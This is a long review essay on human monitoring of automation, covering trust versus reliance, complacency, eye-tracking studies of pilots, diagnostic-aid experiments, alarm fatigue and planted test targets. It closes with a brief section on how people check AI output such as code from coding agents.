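Many philosophers would deny that people can trust a list or a watch. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when they are let down. If a colleague happens to walk past at five to twelve every day, someone might use this as a signal to go and teach. They would be disappointed if the colleague didn't appear, but would feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, because only things with wills can have goodwill.

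Nguyen replies that relying on something is different from taking it for granted. People who have been through an earthquake rely on the ground as much as before, since they have nothing else to stand on, but they can no longer take it for granted. They also speak of the ground betraying them. Nguyen thinks it makes sense to feel betrayed by things that have become part of how a person acts, such as a limb, a memory or a phone, even if those things never promised anything. Tallant agrees that people do trust inanimate objects, but titles the paper *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and describes a basic trust in objects, surroundings and one's own senses that people need before they can form any justified beliefs.

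Another objection is that people who seem to trust a device really trust its makers. Nguyen answers with the example of an old climbing rope. Even if the manufacturer was careful and honest, the climber has to decide whether the rope is still safe after years of use. Similarly, a satellite receiver from a careful and honest manufacturer can become unreliable when its antenna cable comes loose.

Whether "trust" is the right word matters little for explaining missed errors. Jones could say that the officers of the Royal Majesty relied on their receiver without question rather than trusted it, but they would still have missed the same error. The dispute does matter for blame, because a person who feels let down by a machine may overlook the people who designed, installed or maintained it.

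### What a person knows from an unchecked clock

Someone who never questions a display may still be right almost all the time. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell imagined a person who looks at a stopped clock, believing it works, just when it happens to show the right time. The person's belief about the time is true and would ordinarily seem justified, but Russell denied that it was knowledge.

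The usual explanation is that the belief is true by luck. If the person had looked at the stopped clock ten minutes later, it would have shown the same time and the belief would have been false. A working clock's reading would have changed with the time. But at a quick glance the two clocks look the same, so the person can't tell which one they are looking at.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who reads a working clock without checking it knows the time. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the person has never confirmed that the process is reliable. On this view, the person with the working clock knows the time, unlike the person with the stopped clock. Critics object that people should not get credit for an instrument's accuracy when they would have believed it just as readily if it had been broken. They think the person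 also needs some reason to believe the clock is working.

Asking for a reason can lead to endless checking. If people have to check a clock against a second clock before they can know the time, they presumably have to check the second clock too. Coliva's basic trust is one way to stop this regress. A more modest reply is that ordinary background evidence can be enough. Someone who arrived on time yesterday by the same clock has a reason to believe today's reading, though not proof that the clock hasn't stopped since.

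Some records of good service are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. An engine temperature gauge that is stuck on "normal" is right whenever the engine is normal, which is nearly always. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1% chance that the gauge is stuck. After 1,000 trips with a normal engine and a normal reading, the driver may feel much more confident, but the chance should still be 1%, because a stuck gauge would have given the same readings. Only a change in engine temperature could help the driver tell a stuck gauge from a working one. A cold start is a good test, since the needle of a working gauge should begin low and rise.

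Jonathan Vogel (2000) used a fuel gauge to show how people can mistake repetition for confirmation. His driver, Roxanne, has no independent evidence that her gauge is accurate. When it reads full, she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right that time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because she would have counted a wrong reading as another success. The officers made a similar mistake when they plotted the ship's position by hand from the receiver they were supposed to be checking.

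### Whether complacency is only a label

If trust just means not questioning a display, then saying that someone missed a check because they trusted the display is circular. Dekker and Woods (2002) and Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a related complaint about complacency, which they called a folk model, an everyday notion that seems to explain a failure but mostly renames it. In their view, such notions do not break behaviour down into measurable parts, and people can apply them to almost any accident afterwards without risk of being proved wrong.

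The definition used by the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from US pilots and others, shows what they mean. Gawron quotes it as defining complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. Self-satisfaction is no easier to observe than complacency, and investigators usually know that an assumption was unjustified only because they know how the flight ended.

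Blaming complacency can also draw attention away from the display. Gawron's review, following another writer, gives the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as an example of pilots becoming too confident in automation. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had entered the figure while the autopilot was set to control vertical speed, so the plane descended at 3,300 feet a minute. Complacency might explain why the pilots did not catch the mistake, but the mistake was also easy to make and hard to see because the display showed the two settings in nearly the same way.

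Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended complacency, trust and other concepts that Dekker and colleagues had criticised. They argued that researchers can define these concepts by what people do, measure them separately from the outcome, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, the prediction in the 1993 experiment would have failed if people had detected as many failures with constant automation as with changing automation. Researchers can use eye tracking to measure how often people look at the gauges, whether or not a failure follows.

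This is a good answer for experiments, where researchers can compare people who did the same task under different conditions. It is weaker for a single accident, which has no comparison group and seldom has the known optimal rate of checking that Moray asked for. The experiments establish that people often miss failures when automation is steady and checking is difficult or competes with other work, but they don't establish that trust is the reason. People could check less because it takes too much effort, or could miss failures while looking about as often as anyone else, as some did in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment.

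## Do people fail to look, or look and fail to see?

A person can miss an error because they never look at the part of the display that shows it, or because they look at it and notice nothing unusual. The two failures need different remedies. Requiring officers to check the receiver every hour might help a crew that seldom looks at it, but the officers of the Royal Majesty already read its screen 32 times.

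We can't tell from the number of misses whether people failed to look or looked and failed to see. Suppose someone glances at an error five times, with a 30% chance of registering it each time. If the glances are independent, they will miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Someone who glances once, with an 83% chance of registering it, will also miss it 17% of the time. To tell these people apart, researchers have to record where they look as well as what they report.

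### What each explanation predicts

If people miss errors because they are saving attention, they should look at a display less when looking takes more effort or is less likely to help, but usually see what is there when they do look. If trust is the cause, they should read the trusted display correctly but neglect other instruments that could contradict it. If expectation is the cause, they should look at the error and think they saw the usual reading, and they need not look less often. Learned ignoring predicts some failures to look and some failures to see, since habituation to security warnings reduced both eye fixations and brain responses.

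These predictions overlap. People also look less often where they expect nothing new, and someone who is saving attention can shorten each glance instead of skipping it. So finding that people seldom looked doesn't rule out expectation as the cause. But if people look at an error repeatedly and for long enough to read it, saving attention is a poor explanation for why they miss it, because they have already made the effort of looking.

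### Evidence that people look too little

The most direct evidence comes from air traffic control. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers in a simulation with an automated aid for detecting conflicts (two aircraft on course to come too close together). Controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less than those who detected it.

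This fits the economy and trust explanations, but looking less may not have caused controllers to miss the conflicts. A controller who suspects a conflict will keep looking back at the two aircraft, so few fixations could be a result of missing the conflict as well as a cause. Controllers who look less may also differ in other ways, such as skill or tiredness.

Automation can change where people look. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. The flying pilot looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking, for an average of 48 seconds with the autopilot on and 213 seconds with it off. The monitoring pilot, whose job includes catching the flying pilot's mistakes, looked at it for 40 seconds with the autopilot on and 59 with it off.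 Both pilots looked more at the main navigation instrument with the autopilot on. Jarvis suggests that two pilots who shift their attention in parallel may share blind spots. But a pilot who isn't flying by hand needs the attitude indicator less, and time spent looking at an instrument doesn't show whether anyone missed an error on it.

Pilots' general pattern of looking also fits the idea that people direct attention where it is useful. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) tested a model that uses four factors to predict how people divide their attention: how much a display stands out, how much effort it takes to look at it, how often they expect it to change, and how valuable its information is. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with where pilots looked in a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit, accounting for about 72% of the variation. Because the model includes expectation, its success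 doesn't favour economy over expectation as an explanation. It also doesn't show what pilots take in when they look.

### Putting the gauges where people are looking

In 1997, Duley, Westerman and colleagues tested whether people miss failures on automated gauges only because they are looking elsewhere. They laid the gauges over the task that people were doing by hand, so that people had to look at the gauges to do it, but still found the complacency effect. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites this experiment as an early sign that people can look at an automated display without taking it in.

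But people can have the gauges in view without attending to them. Someone can concentrate on the manual task and ignore the gauges superimposed on it, much as people counting basketball passes failed to notice the gorilla. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, the people with reliable automation looked as often as everyone else and still missed failures.

People receive some contrary evidence without looking for it. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 simulator experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than without one, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They may not have noticed the feel, or they may have noticed it but believed the aid instead.

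### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Airliners have a mode display, a set of short codes that show what the autopilot and automatic throttle are doing. When a code changes, a green box briefly appears around it. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a 2004 report in which Boeing researchers said 30 to 40% of these changes go undetected. That figure doesn't show whether the pilots who missed a change had looked at the display.

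Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) investigated this question by tracking pilots' eye movements. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, following real airline checklists and procedures. They had to handle changes to their runway, altitude and speed, and the researchers sometimes put false codes on the mode display to see whether the pilots would notice.

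The pilots monitored basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed automatically.

Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes an event in which researchers put a cruising aircraft in a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it from starting its descent at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the mode needed to descend, VNAV PTH, before reaching that point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the code VNAV ALT and done nothing about it, so not looking can explain at most seven of the 16 failures.

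The nine pilots may have read the code correctly without realising what it meant for the descent. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and didn't understand why. Mumaw and Billman accept that the pilots may have been unaware of the code or not understood it. A larger code would not help a pilot who doesn't know what VNAV ALT does. The Royal Majesty case is clearer on this point, because the ship's officers testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant.

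### People who checked everything and still followed wrong advice

Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked before accepting an automated diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The system controlled oxygen, cabin pressure and three other conditions automatically until a fault set off an alarm. The student then had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

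Fourteen students diagnosed the faults themselves throughout the experiment. The other 42 had an automated aid for part of it. For a third of them, the aid only gave a diagnosis, for another third it also listed what to do, and for the rest it carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. All the students had trained on the system and passed a test. The researchers told those with the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

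The simulation hid each tank level, flow rate and graph until the student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore compare the readings each student opened with the ones needed to confirm the diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings, harder ones required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two test actions.

The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aid was available in the middle three blocks and diagnosed all 18 of those faults correctly. Students who used it got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91% for students without it. But at the end of the fourth block, the aid misdiagnosed a seventh fault.

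Up to then, students with the aid had made an average of 93.5% of the necessary checks, and this share had not fallen significantly over time. But they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They also checked the hardest faults a little less thoroughly than the simplest (91% compared with 98%). This looks like a sensible way to save attention, since they mostly gave up checks they could do without.

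Even so, 18 of the 42 accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the 18 had left out part of the necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. How much of the work the aid did made no significant difference.

Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Those who accepted it spent about as long as usual, as if the readings had confirmed it. Manzey and colleagues infer that some of them kept up the routine of checking but no longer paid attention to the numbers. They think it unlikely that these students misunderstood the readings or explained them away, because they were well trained and the contradiction was unmistakable. But the extra time may not be why the others caught the error, since anyone who notices a surprising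 number will probably keep looking at it.

The second experiment tested what people had taken in. All 88 participants were engineering students and used the aid that carried out repairs. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student then had to say what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the important readings compared with one another.

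Eleven of the 88 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not completed the check. The other five had opened every reading they needed, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower, and one could not recall how two readings compared. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why they had followed it.

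The nitrogen flow would have been at its standard level if the aid had been right, so the three students reported what they had reason to expect, like the students who saw a red six of spades and reported an ordinary card. But people also fill gaps in their memory with what they expect, as they do when drawing coins from memory. The three may have misread the flow, or they may have read it correctly, forgotten it and later worked out what it must have been.

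Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, report the same experiment on the same 88 people, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

### What an early failure changes

Half of the 88 students also received a wrong diagnosis for their first fault. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

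| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept its final error. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the trust explanation predicts that people become less careful as successes accumulate.

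The researchers also asked students to rate their trust in the aid. Among those who had 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply after an early failure and was still low after the first five. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 successes to make up for one early failure.

Students' checking did not follow their trust in the system. Those who had seen an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up as their trust recovered. This mismatch between trust and behavior was helpful, unlike the one among Skitka's students, who doubted their aid but still missed events that it failed to announce.

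The evidence that the extra checking prevented the errors is weaker. The figures for checking come only from the students who had 20 correct diagnoses, and an early failure barely changed the number of errors in that group (two compared with three). Most of the benefit was among students who had only five correct diagnoses, where errors fell from six to none. The benefit may fade as time passes after the early failure, but the groups are too small to tell.

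### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Across the two experiments, 29 students with the aid accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the information they needed to tell that it was wrong. With so few people, the true share of such errors made after a full check could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. In two 2008 experiments by Bahner and colleagues with a similar task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues attribute most of those errors to incomplete checking. So people accept wrong diagnoses both with and without a full check, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often each happens.

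The evidence about what people took in depends on only five students. Their poor recall is still unlikely to be due to chance, because only four of the 77 students who caught the error could not recall all the readings they had checked. If both groups were equally likely to have trouble recalling the readings, a difference at least this large would occur in only about one in 5,000 experiments.

But a difference in recall doesn't show that the students who made the error had failed to see the reading. A student who notices that a reading contradicts the aid is likely to remember it, while one who notices nothing odd may forget it within seconds. The students who made the error may have seen the reading without comparing it with the diagnosis, then forgotten it.

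The simulation also recorded clicks but not eye movements, so a student could open a reading and look at something else for most of the ten seconds. Some of the 16 students who completed the check may therefore have failed to look.

An eye tracker would help answer this question by recording where people look, but it can't show what they take in. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots' minds sometimes wander, so a pilot may look at an instrument while thinking about a holiday. A pilot who is listening to a complicated radio instruction may also look at a display without reading it. Pilots can also notice a rapidly changing airspeed out of the corner of their eye, which an eye tracker wouldn't record as a fixation on the display.

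Eye tracking has not provided a standard for good monitoring either. Mumaw, Billman and Feary, in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, reviewed the research on airline pilots and concluded that nobody had found a meaningful pattern of eye movements across the whole cockpit. They argue that monitoring mainly involves making sense of a situation. Skilled pilots use what they know to predict what an instrument should show, then check whether it does. Expectation can help people find errors, because a pilot who doesn't know what a reading should be may not recognise that it is wrong. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, still lists the difference between looking at information and processing it as a gap in the research.

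### An experiment that could separate the possibilities

In a better experiment, researchers would make sure that people looked at the error, then ask some of them about it immediately. An eye tracker could detect when a person's eyes were moving towards a reading, and a computer could replace the correct number with a wrong one before the eyes reached it. People see little during such a movement, so the change itself would not attract their attention.

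The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. In the first group, the screen would go blank as soon as a person had looked at the wrong number, and they would have to pick the number from several options. The second group would answer the same question ten seconds later. The third would continue without interruption and accept or reject the aid's diagnosis. The fourth would do the same, but the wrong number would be on the display from the start, whether or not they looked at it.

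If people miss errors mainly because they don't look, the fourth group should accept the wrong diagnosis much more often than the third. If they look but don't take in the number, many in the first group should fail to pick it. If they see it and forget it, the first group should do well and the second badly. If both groups do well but the third still accepts the diagnosis, people in the third must have misunderstood the number, failed to compare it with the diagnosis, or decided to believe the aid. Asking them afterwards what such a number would mean could identify those who misunderstood it. Giving people several numbers to choose from is better than asking whether they noticed anything, because people who say they noticed nothing can still guess better than chance.

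Researchers could ask each person only once, because the question would alert them to later errors, so they would need many participants. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, about 20% of students who had seen no early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, and about half of all the students who accepted it had completed the check. That suggests only about one person in ten completes the check and still accepts the wrong diagnosis. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 10% from one of 5%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, or more than 1,700 in total. Each of the 88 students in the experiment came in on three separate days and received €70. At that rate, payments alone for the larger study would come to about €120,000.

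## Does knowing that a display can be wrong help people notice?

The easiest way to encourage people to check a display is to tell them it can be wrong. The students in Skitka's experiment heard such a warning before their simulated flights, and Manzey and colleagues told their participants to check every diagnosis, but both groups still let many of the aids' errors through. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped people catch some errors.

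### Hearing about failures and seeing them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared a warning alone with a warning combined with experience. They trained 24 engineering students on a version of the same life-support simulation and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. When a fault occurred, an automated aid sounded an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the repair steps for the student to carry out.

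All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid then caught all ten faults for about half of them and missed two of the ten for the others. The second group recorded every fault, and the experimenter reviewed their results with them after each 20-minute unit, so they knew the aid had failed.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Students made an omission error if they did not respond to an unreported fault before conditions in the cabin became extremely critical.

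| | Warning only | Warning and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Omission errors at the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |

Seeing the aid miss faults made a large difference. Students who had only been warned seem to have learned nearly as much from one missed fault during the test as the others did from two in training. However, the numbers are small, and a few results seem to be missing. About 12 students had only the warning, but their percentages fit 8 of 10 students and then 2 of 9.

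Experience with missed faults did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them accepted it, and the share was nearly the same whether or not they had seen the aid fail. The experiment had so few students that it could easily have failed to detect a difference of 30 percentage points. But the amount of checking students did also suggests that the experience didn't help. On the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis.

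In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper ran the reverse of this experiment, with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, trainees who saw these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not open more readings while the aid was silent. Reichenbach and colleagues note that a 2008 paper by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey also found that trainees checked more after seeing failures.

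Bahner and colleagues conclude that people can distrust one function of a device and still trust another. This seems to contradict Foroughi and colleagues, whose participants spread their attention equally over more and less reliable displays. The two findings may be compatible because people find it easier to learn how a system fails than how often. The displays in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment differed only in their error rates, which a person would have to keep count to notice, whereas a trainee needs only one example to learn that an alarm can stay silent.

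### More practice and a turn at manual control

There is little evidence for another possible benefit of practice, that it makes checks quicker and better. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews experiments in which people steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. In one, people practised all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before an automatic system took over the gauges. The extra half-hour did not reduce the number of failures they missed. In later experiments, people who practised longer by hand detected a slightly higher share of failures, but the difference could have been due to chance. Longer practice with the automation brought no improvement. Feedback on their performance did not help people detect failures either.

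A short period of manual work in the middle of the task did help. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993) in which the automation caught 87.5% of gauge malfunctions. After 40 minutes, some participants had to watch the gauges without it for ten minutes. They had detected about as many automation failures as the other participants before this, and they detected more afterwards.

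Timing may explain why ten minutes of manual work helped when an extra half-hour of practice beforehand did not. People who take over the gauges have to deal with every malfunction, not just the one in eight that the automation misses, so they return to monitoring with a fresh memory of how often gauges go wrong. People who practice at the start get the same experience, but they then spend a long time watching the automation mostly succeed.

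*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The conclusion about practice fits these results, but the one about training is too broad if it includes training in which the aid fails. Manzey and colleagues found that an early wrong diagnosis from the aid made people less likely to accept a later wrong one.

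### Whether people miss only the first failure

If people learn to check after a single failure, they should miss the first one and catch the rest. The warning-only students came close to this pattern, with omission errors falling from 80% to 22%.

The improvement was smaller in a NASA experiment by Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*. Sixty non-pilots made two simulated landings. About ten seconds before the first touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The screens then went blank, and participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. On the second landing, a small plane flew across the runway instead.

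| | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Automation controlled everything | 85% | 45% |
| Automation controlled speed only | 50% | 35% |
| No automation | 75% | 70% |
| All participants | 70% | 50% |

Of the 42 people who missed the truck, 27 also missed the plane, even though the questions had given them a strong hint that something might be there. Of the 18 who had noticed the truck, 3 missed the plane.

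Kennedy and colleagues think that people with full automation had spare attention and used it on the second landing, whereas people flying by hand had none. Workload ratings fit this explanation, because people with full automation rated the second landing as more demanding than the first, while the other participants' overall ratings fell. But each condition had only 20 people. Eight people with full automation missed the truck and then noticed the plane, compared with two who flew by hand, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 15 experiments. The truck also came first for everyone, so part of the overall improvement may have come from the plane being easier to spot.

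In other experiments, people continued to miss failures after the first one. The automation in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues failed at least twice every ten minutes, yet people whose automation had constant reliability detected only a third of its failures. They may not have realized what they were missing. In the life-support simulation, an unreported fault eventually pushes the cabin into a dangerous state that is hard to overlook, but a gauge that drifts and then returns to normal leaves no trace. People can learn from a first failure only if they find out about it, and a silent error like the one on the Royal Majesty may go unnoticed until the ship runs aground.

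### Planting errors for people to find

Supervisors can create test failures instead of waiting for real ones. At many airports, software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns immediately afterwards that the item was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require this system to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. They also found that some of the images look unrealistic. This could make the system less effective, because screeners might learn to spot the flaws in the images instead of the weapons.

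*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. The airports may differ in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the planted images.

Becker and colleagues therefore tested the method in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. For some students, the added displays were scattered among the others and all contained a T. For other students, they came in a single burst and half contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but students took about 8% longer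 to decide that a T was absent.

The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O but the planted displays contained only one of these letters, they got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, mainly because students less often failed to look at the target (12.5% of targets compared with 17.8%). They looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but did not examine more of the display, which suggests why the benefit was narrow.

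In the last experiment, planted targets helped people find the commonly planted letter even without feedback on their answers. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making that kind of target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because without it people learn nothing from the planted targets they miss, which are about 30% of the total.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in seven earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, only bursts of frequent targets improved the detection of rare targets. Neither slower responses nor searching in pairs helped. But the bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, perhaps because people rarely mistake an L for a T, whereas weapons in a crowded bag are harder to tell from harmless objects.

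Even a small rise in false alarms can matter when targets are rare. Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon and planted images raise detection by 7.6 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking experiment. Screeners would find one extra weapon for about every 13,000 bags. If false alarms also rose by one percentage point, they would search about 130 more harmless bags for each extra weapon found. An airport would probably accept that ratio, but a proofreader looking for typos might not.

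The effect of a burst outlasts the burst. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who had received feedback only while targets were common kept reporting targets more readily in later blocks where targets were rare. This shows that the effect lasts into the next part of a session, but not whether it lasts for weeks. In Becker and colleagues' scattered method, the planted targets never stopped, so the results don't show what happens after they stop.

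False feedback can also make people expect more targets. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, who told people that they had missed targets in some displays that contained none. These people then found more of the real targets. In a mammography task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, and people became too ready to report cancer. An employer who did this would also be lying to staff, who might stop believing any feedback once they found out.

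Planting enough targets takes time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000. At that rate, a clinic would have to add about 11,000 scans with known cancers to every 100,000 ordinary ones to raise the share with cancer to 10%, which still counts as rare in the laboratory. The paper also reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each scan.

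Planting an error is harder in a display that people are using to steer a ship. Airport software can remove a false gun from the screen as soon as the screener responds, but a crew may act on a false position while the navigation receiver is showing it. The company that ran the Royal Majesty could have disconnected the antenna during a drill, with a second officer watching the correct position, or set up the same fault in a simulator. If the laboratory results carry over, officers who had found the codes SOL and DR this way would look for those codes later, but would not necessarily notice that the depth alarm was set to 0 metres.

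### Changing the question, the warning or the number of alarms

In the visual search experiments, asking people to pick the item most like the target, whether or not a target was present, greatly reduced the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues point out that this is hard to use in practice, because people then pick something in every display and a screener can't open every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, but the prevalence effect came back at that step.

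Designers can also keep changing how a warning looks. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, this seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the decline in students' rejection of risky apps, and the benefit lasted the full three weeks. But a warning light that looks different every day is harder to recognize, which is a drawback for displays that people must read quickly.

Hospitals can address the problem more directly by removing alarms that need no response. Drew and colleagues' figures from San Francisco suggest that fixing the weak signal of the one patient who set off so many alarms could have cut the total almost in half. About four in five of the remaining alarms would still have been false.

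A delay could remove more alarms. If the monitors had waited 30 seconds before sounding for a fast heart rhythm, nurses would have heard 12 true alarms instead of 168, excluding the patient with the implanted device. But in each of those 12 emergencies, the alarm would have sounded half a minute later.

Fewer alarms won't necessarily lead nurses to respond better. The manual on managing alarms reduced their ineffective responses only slightly, and neither a manual nor fewer alarms can do much to help a nurse who is busy with another patient.

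### What the four explanations predicted

The four explanations all predict that people will respond better when fewer alarms are false, so success with that measure would not favour any one of them. They differ on which of the other measures should work, so testing those would be more informative.

| Measure | Economy of attention | Expectation | Learned ignoring | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
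| Warning that a system can fail | Helps if it raises the estimated risk | Little help | Little help | Helps if trust is a belief | Many errors remained |
| Seeing the system fail | Helps | Helps with similar failures | No clear prediction | Helps generally | Helped with similar failures |
| More practice beforehand | Helps if checks get easier | No help | No help | No help | No clear help |
| Planted targets | Help | Help with similar targets | Help | No clear prediction | Helped with similar targets |
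| Warnings that change in appearance | No help | Help | Help | No help | Helped |

Expectation explains the findings best, because it predicts that people will get better only at finding the kind of error they have met. But the eye-tracking results don't support the usual account of how expectation works, which is that people miss rare targets because they demand too much evidence. If that were true, planted targets should help people recognize more of the targets they look at. Becker and colleagues found no significant change in that, and expectation seems instead to have changed where people looked.

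This brings it closer to economy of attention, which can also explain why the benefits are narrow. A student who has seen an alarm stay silent has reason to expect more silent failures, but not more wrong diagnoses. The phone experiment is the hardest result to explain this way. A new colour or layout did not make the apps riskier or the permissions easier to check, so people who were weighing risk against effort should have treated all the screens alike.

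If people trust a device as a whole, any failure should make them more careful with all of it, but this did not happen with Bahner and colleagues' students. Checking should also decline as trust returns, yet the students who saw an early wrong diagnosis kept checking after their trust had recovered. Nguyen's version could fit both results, because a person might stop questioning one function at a time and might keep questioning a function even after their trust rating rises. Nguyen's version is harder to test because it can accommodate both results.

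### Going back to a repaired display

A person who has dismissed a display has to learn to trust it again once someone repairs it. The closest evidence comes from a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which students needed to see a diagnostic aid be right about 20 times to regain the trust they had lost after one failure. But those students had to deal with the aid at every fault, so they kept seeing that it was right. An office worker who no longer looks at the wall clock doesn't see that it is now correct.

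Research on learned irrelevance suggests that even looking again might not be enough at first. The Royal Majesty may be an example. After the cruise line moved the antenna and reception improved, the codes SOL and DR became a better sign of serious trouble. If the officers had learned to disregard the codes on earlier voyages, four months of better reception did not undo that learning, perhaps because the codes appeared too rarely for them to learn anything new.

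Telling people that a display has been corrected may work better than warning them that it can fail. "This aid can fail" leaves out when to look and what to look for, but "the clock was corrected this morning" is a specific fact that people can confirm once with a phone. In the extinguisher study, a single deliberate search was enough for people to learn a location they had overlooked for years. A visible change should also help, since a habituated response tends to return when the stimulus changes. When someone repairs the office clock, it is therefore worth announcing the repair and perhaps hanging the clock in a different place, especially if some of the staff still subtract twelve minutes.

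## Do the findings hold for people who check the work of AI systems?

Most people in the experiments so far watched gauges, alarms or simple diagnostic aids. People now also check the computer code, medical readings and planned actions that AI systems produce. This work differs from reading a gauge in ways that could change how often and why people miss errors.

### How AI output differs from a gauge

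A gauge has a normal reading, so a driver who knows that the needle belongs in the middle can spot a wrong reading without understanding the engine. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on request, produces something new each time, so its earlier work doesn't show what the next piece should look like. To check each piece, a person has to work out the right answer or think of a test that a wrong answer would fail.

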